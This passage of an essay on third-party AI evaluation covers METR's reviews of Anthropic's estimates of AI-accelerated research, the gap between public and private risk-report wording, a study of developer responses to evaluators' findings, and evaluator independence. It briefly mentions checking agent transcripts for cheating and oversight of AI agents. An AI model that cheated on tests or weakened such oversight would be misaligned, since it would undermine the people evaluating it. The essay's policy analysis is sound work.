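The published evidence still lets readers see that the estimate depends heavily on how METR analysed the index, and decide for themselves whether to include other developers' models. It also shows how much the unreleased models matter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there had been one jump, with the Mythos models, and otherwise no change of pace. He thinks the results for internal models rule out that argument, and they raise the estimate from about 1.7 in an earlier system card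 to about 1.9. But outsiders can't rerun the benchmarks on a model that Anthropic hasn't released.

Readers can also compare METR's conclusion with the developer's published policy. Cotra did so after reading her colleagues' report and concluded that Anthropic had apparently already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

They can't check the estimate that AI caused 80% of the speed-up in the same way, and they have even less information about what will happen next. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Governments would probably care about that finding more than anything else in the report, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

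Hiding the evidence matters more because the evidence was unclear. METR explains that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to put it together. Cotra's case for openness is strongest for evidence of this kind, because other scientists might interpret it differently. One honest witness may be enough to confirm that a developer ran 50 attempts and recorded 50 failures. But an estimate such as "about twice as fast" depends on how the evaluator weighs ambiguous data, and a second team might arrive at 1.4 times as fast.

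Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is about how to ensure that results are useful now that leading companies have promised outside evaluators access to their operations. The title fits METR's case well, since METR had more access than almost any evaluator before it, yet readers got only a small part of its best evidence.

Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the assessment. He suggested that Congress should want to see the full report, and supported another writer's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Unlike evaluators, members of Congress answer to voters, and they could read the evidence without giving it to Anthropic's rivals. But they would need expert help to interpret it, and many such experts work for developers or evaluators.

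The assessment was also an easy test of METR's independence, because its main finding supported Amodei's public position. In September he had argued that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and had called on the industry to slow down. A finding the company disliked would reveal more about how the arrangement works.

### A risk report and its private version

METR published something closer to that on the same day, in its review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic had written in the public version that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported this in August as the company's belief that its research was not yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

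METR had also read the private version. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. The company then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

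Anthropic's public sentence was not false, since it agreed with the company's central estimate, but it made a close call sound clear. Nobody can measure such a thing precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. Readers could not have discovered this from the public report, but METR could because it had both versions, and Anthropic did not use its right of redaction to stop METR from telling the public. This is the best evidence that an evaluator can do something for readers that a published description of a method can't.

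An earlier review gives a second example. METR (2026) published its verdict on the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report in May. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable model of its own, automating research and development. METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion, for several reasons:

- Anthropic relied partly on a survey of its staff about how they used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse and poorly framed to reveal much about the risk.
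- Anthropic had counted one missing answer in the survey as a negative answer.
- The argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating it fully.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. Anthropic drafted changes to the report in response, and METR reviewed those too.

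Any competent reader could find some of these faults, such as the framing of the questions, in a full description of the survey. To find the miscounted answer, a reader would need the raw responses. An evaluator with access can find both kinds of fault. However, the February report also relied heavily on private evidence, such as Anthropic's internal tests of AI research and its monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR gave readers an expert opinion on the report's argument, but it did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

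### Whether companies act on outside findings

An evaluator might find a danger, tell the public and see nothing change. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three colleagues published in November 2026, is the largest attempt to find out how often this happens.

Casper and colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports published by government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings about leading models. They then picked out the adverse findings, meaning results about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a credible hazard under the developers' own safety policies. For each significant risk, they looked for a public record that the company had taken specific action, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access,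 and had cited the finding as the reason.

| Findings | Number |
|---|---|
| All distinct findings | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer | 211 |
| Of the 211, findings with a documented effect on policy | 40 |
| Of the 211, findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Of the 179, findings with no specific and proportionate public response from the company | 154 (86%) |

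Only one of the 40 effects on policy involved binding action.

The 86% may include faults that companies fixed quietly, or fixed without crediting the people who found them, because the study would count both cases as no response. It therefore does not mean that companies ignored 86% of serious findings. Companies have reason to fix faults quietly, since announcing a fix also reveals the fault. Some findings may also have concerned models that the company was about to replace. Casper and colleagues conclude only that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond to such findings in a way that outsiders can attribute and verify.

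That is still a serious gap if evaluators are to act for the public, because the public can't tell whether a developer fixed a problem without announcing it or didn't fix it at all. METR's gpt-oss review listed each recommendation and what OpenAI did about it, which shows that the gap is easy to close. Developers and evaluators could agree in advance to publish such a list, with the dangerous details removed.

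The study also compares AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It recommends formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. Such procedures would require developers to act on evaluators' findings, which they can now ignore even after granting access.

### How independent the evaluators are

The main objection to the arrangement is that evaluators need the developers' goodwill. Access is voluntary, so a company that dislikes an evaluator's conclusions can decline to invite it back. METR says that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that this affected the pilot. It let companies leave silently, challenged redactions only when they seemed rather important, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also tried not to invite striking comparisons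 between the companies.

Leaving out claims an evaluator can't defend is good practice in any report, but readers lose more when the evaluator avoids comparisons. A customer or regulator would want to know which of the four companies monitors its agents least well, and METR was better placed than anyone to give an opinion. METR stands by its conclusions and calls the pilot an excellent step forward. One reader replied that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That may change if more companies want an evaluator's approval, or if a law requires them to get it.

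Companies' control over what evaluators publish has weakened, though unevenly. Some of METR's earlier agreements required it to submit reports for approval. When a reader asked what was missing from the report on GPT-5, METR staff member Lucas Sato listed details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. He said none of this had affected METR's conclusions. In the 2026 pilot, companies received a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. METR made only minor changes, to correct inaccuracies or add information.

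Confidentiality also limits what evaluators can say outside their reports. METR tells its staff not to comment on developers on the basis of non-public information, and to avoid sweeping statements, such as that no company is close to a certain ability, except in official communications. Companies could hardly trust METR without such rules, but the outsiders who know most about a developer therefore have to be more careful than anyone else when they discuss it in public. Sharing secrets also creates more places to steal them from. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026, one involving the theft of a key for using public models. It believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

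Few people can do this work. METR's website lists 27 technical staff, and METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Most people with experience of testing advanced models have worked at a developer, at an evaluator or alongside people who do. They are likely to have friends at the companies they examine, and may hope to work there. METR tries to reduce conflicts of interest and discloses those that remain. Its ban on donations from the companies' employees removes one source of pressure, but such policies cannot stop evaluators from caring what former colleagues think.

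Anthropic plans to address worries about independence partly by using several evaluators. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out its plan to embed people from several organisations, with access like that of the company's own risk teams, to verify safety practices and report incidents. If one evaluator is too friendly to Anthropic, another can contradict it. This helps most if the evaluators reach their conclusions separately and have different funders, though it helps less while Anthropic chooses all of them. Anthropic also says that embedded evaluators do not reduce its own accountability, and make that accountability easier to verify.

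METR has claimed less for itself than some of its supporters claim for it. In an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said it had never intended to claim to have audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. Its access has grown a great deal since then, but it still can't order a company to hand over a document or delay a release, as an official inspector in some other industries could.

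### What an evaluator can replace

One careful reader can do some of what publication is meant to achieve. An evaluator can confirm that a developer ran the tests it described, read the transcripts for signs of cheating, and count the runs the developer left out. It can also compare a company's public statements with its internal ones, as METR did with the August report. For dangerous material, such as questions about growing a virus, sharing it with a few trusted readers is clearly better than publishing it.

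The arrangement works best when the developer has first published something specific for the evaluator to check. Anthropic has proposed three measurements that could be used this way: how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. If Anthropic publishes one of these figures and describes how it calculated it, and an evaluator confirms that the calculation is right, readers have good reason to believe the figure. Without the description, readers can only guess what the confirmed figure means.

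An evaluator is a poor substitute for the public when the point of publishing is to let many people think about a problem. Two and a half people at METR had 11 weeks to interpret data that Anthropic's own researchers found ambiguous. They may have got it right, but an outside statistician who could have spotted a mistake will never see the redacted evidence, and rival developers can't use it to make their own systems safer. METR can share general lessons with other companies, but not the confidential details they would need to copy what the first company did.

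An evaluator's report also cannot replace the evidence that readers need to judge the evaluator. METR has earned some trust by criticising Anthropic's reports in public and admitting where its own terms were weak. A newer evaluator that was friendlier to developers could publish an equally confident conclusion, cite equally deep access and redact the same kinds of evidence. Readers could compare the two only on the parts of their methods that both had published.
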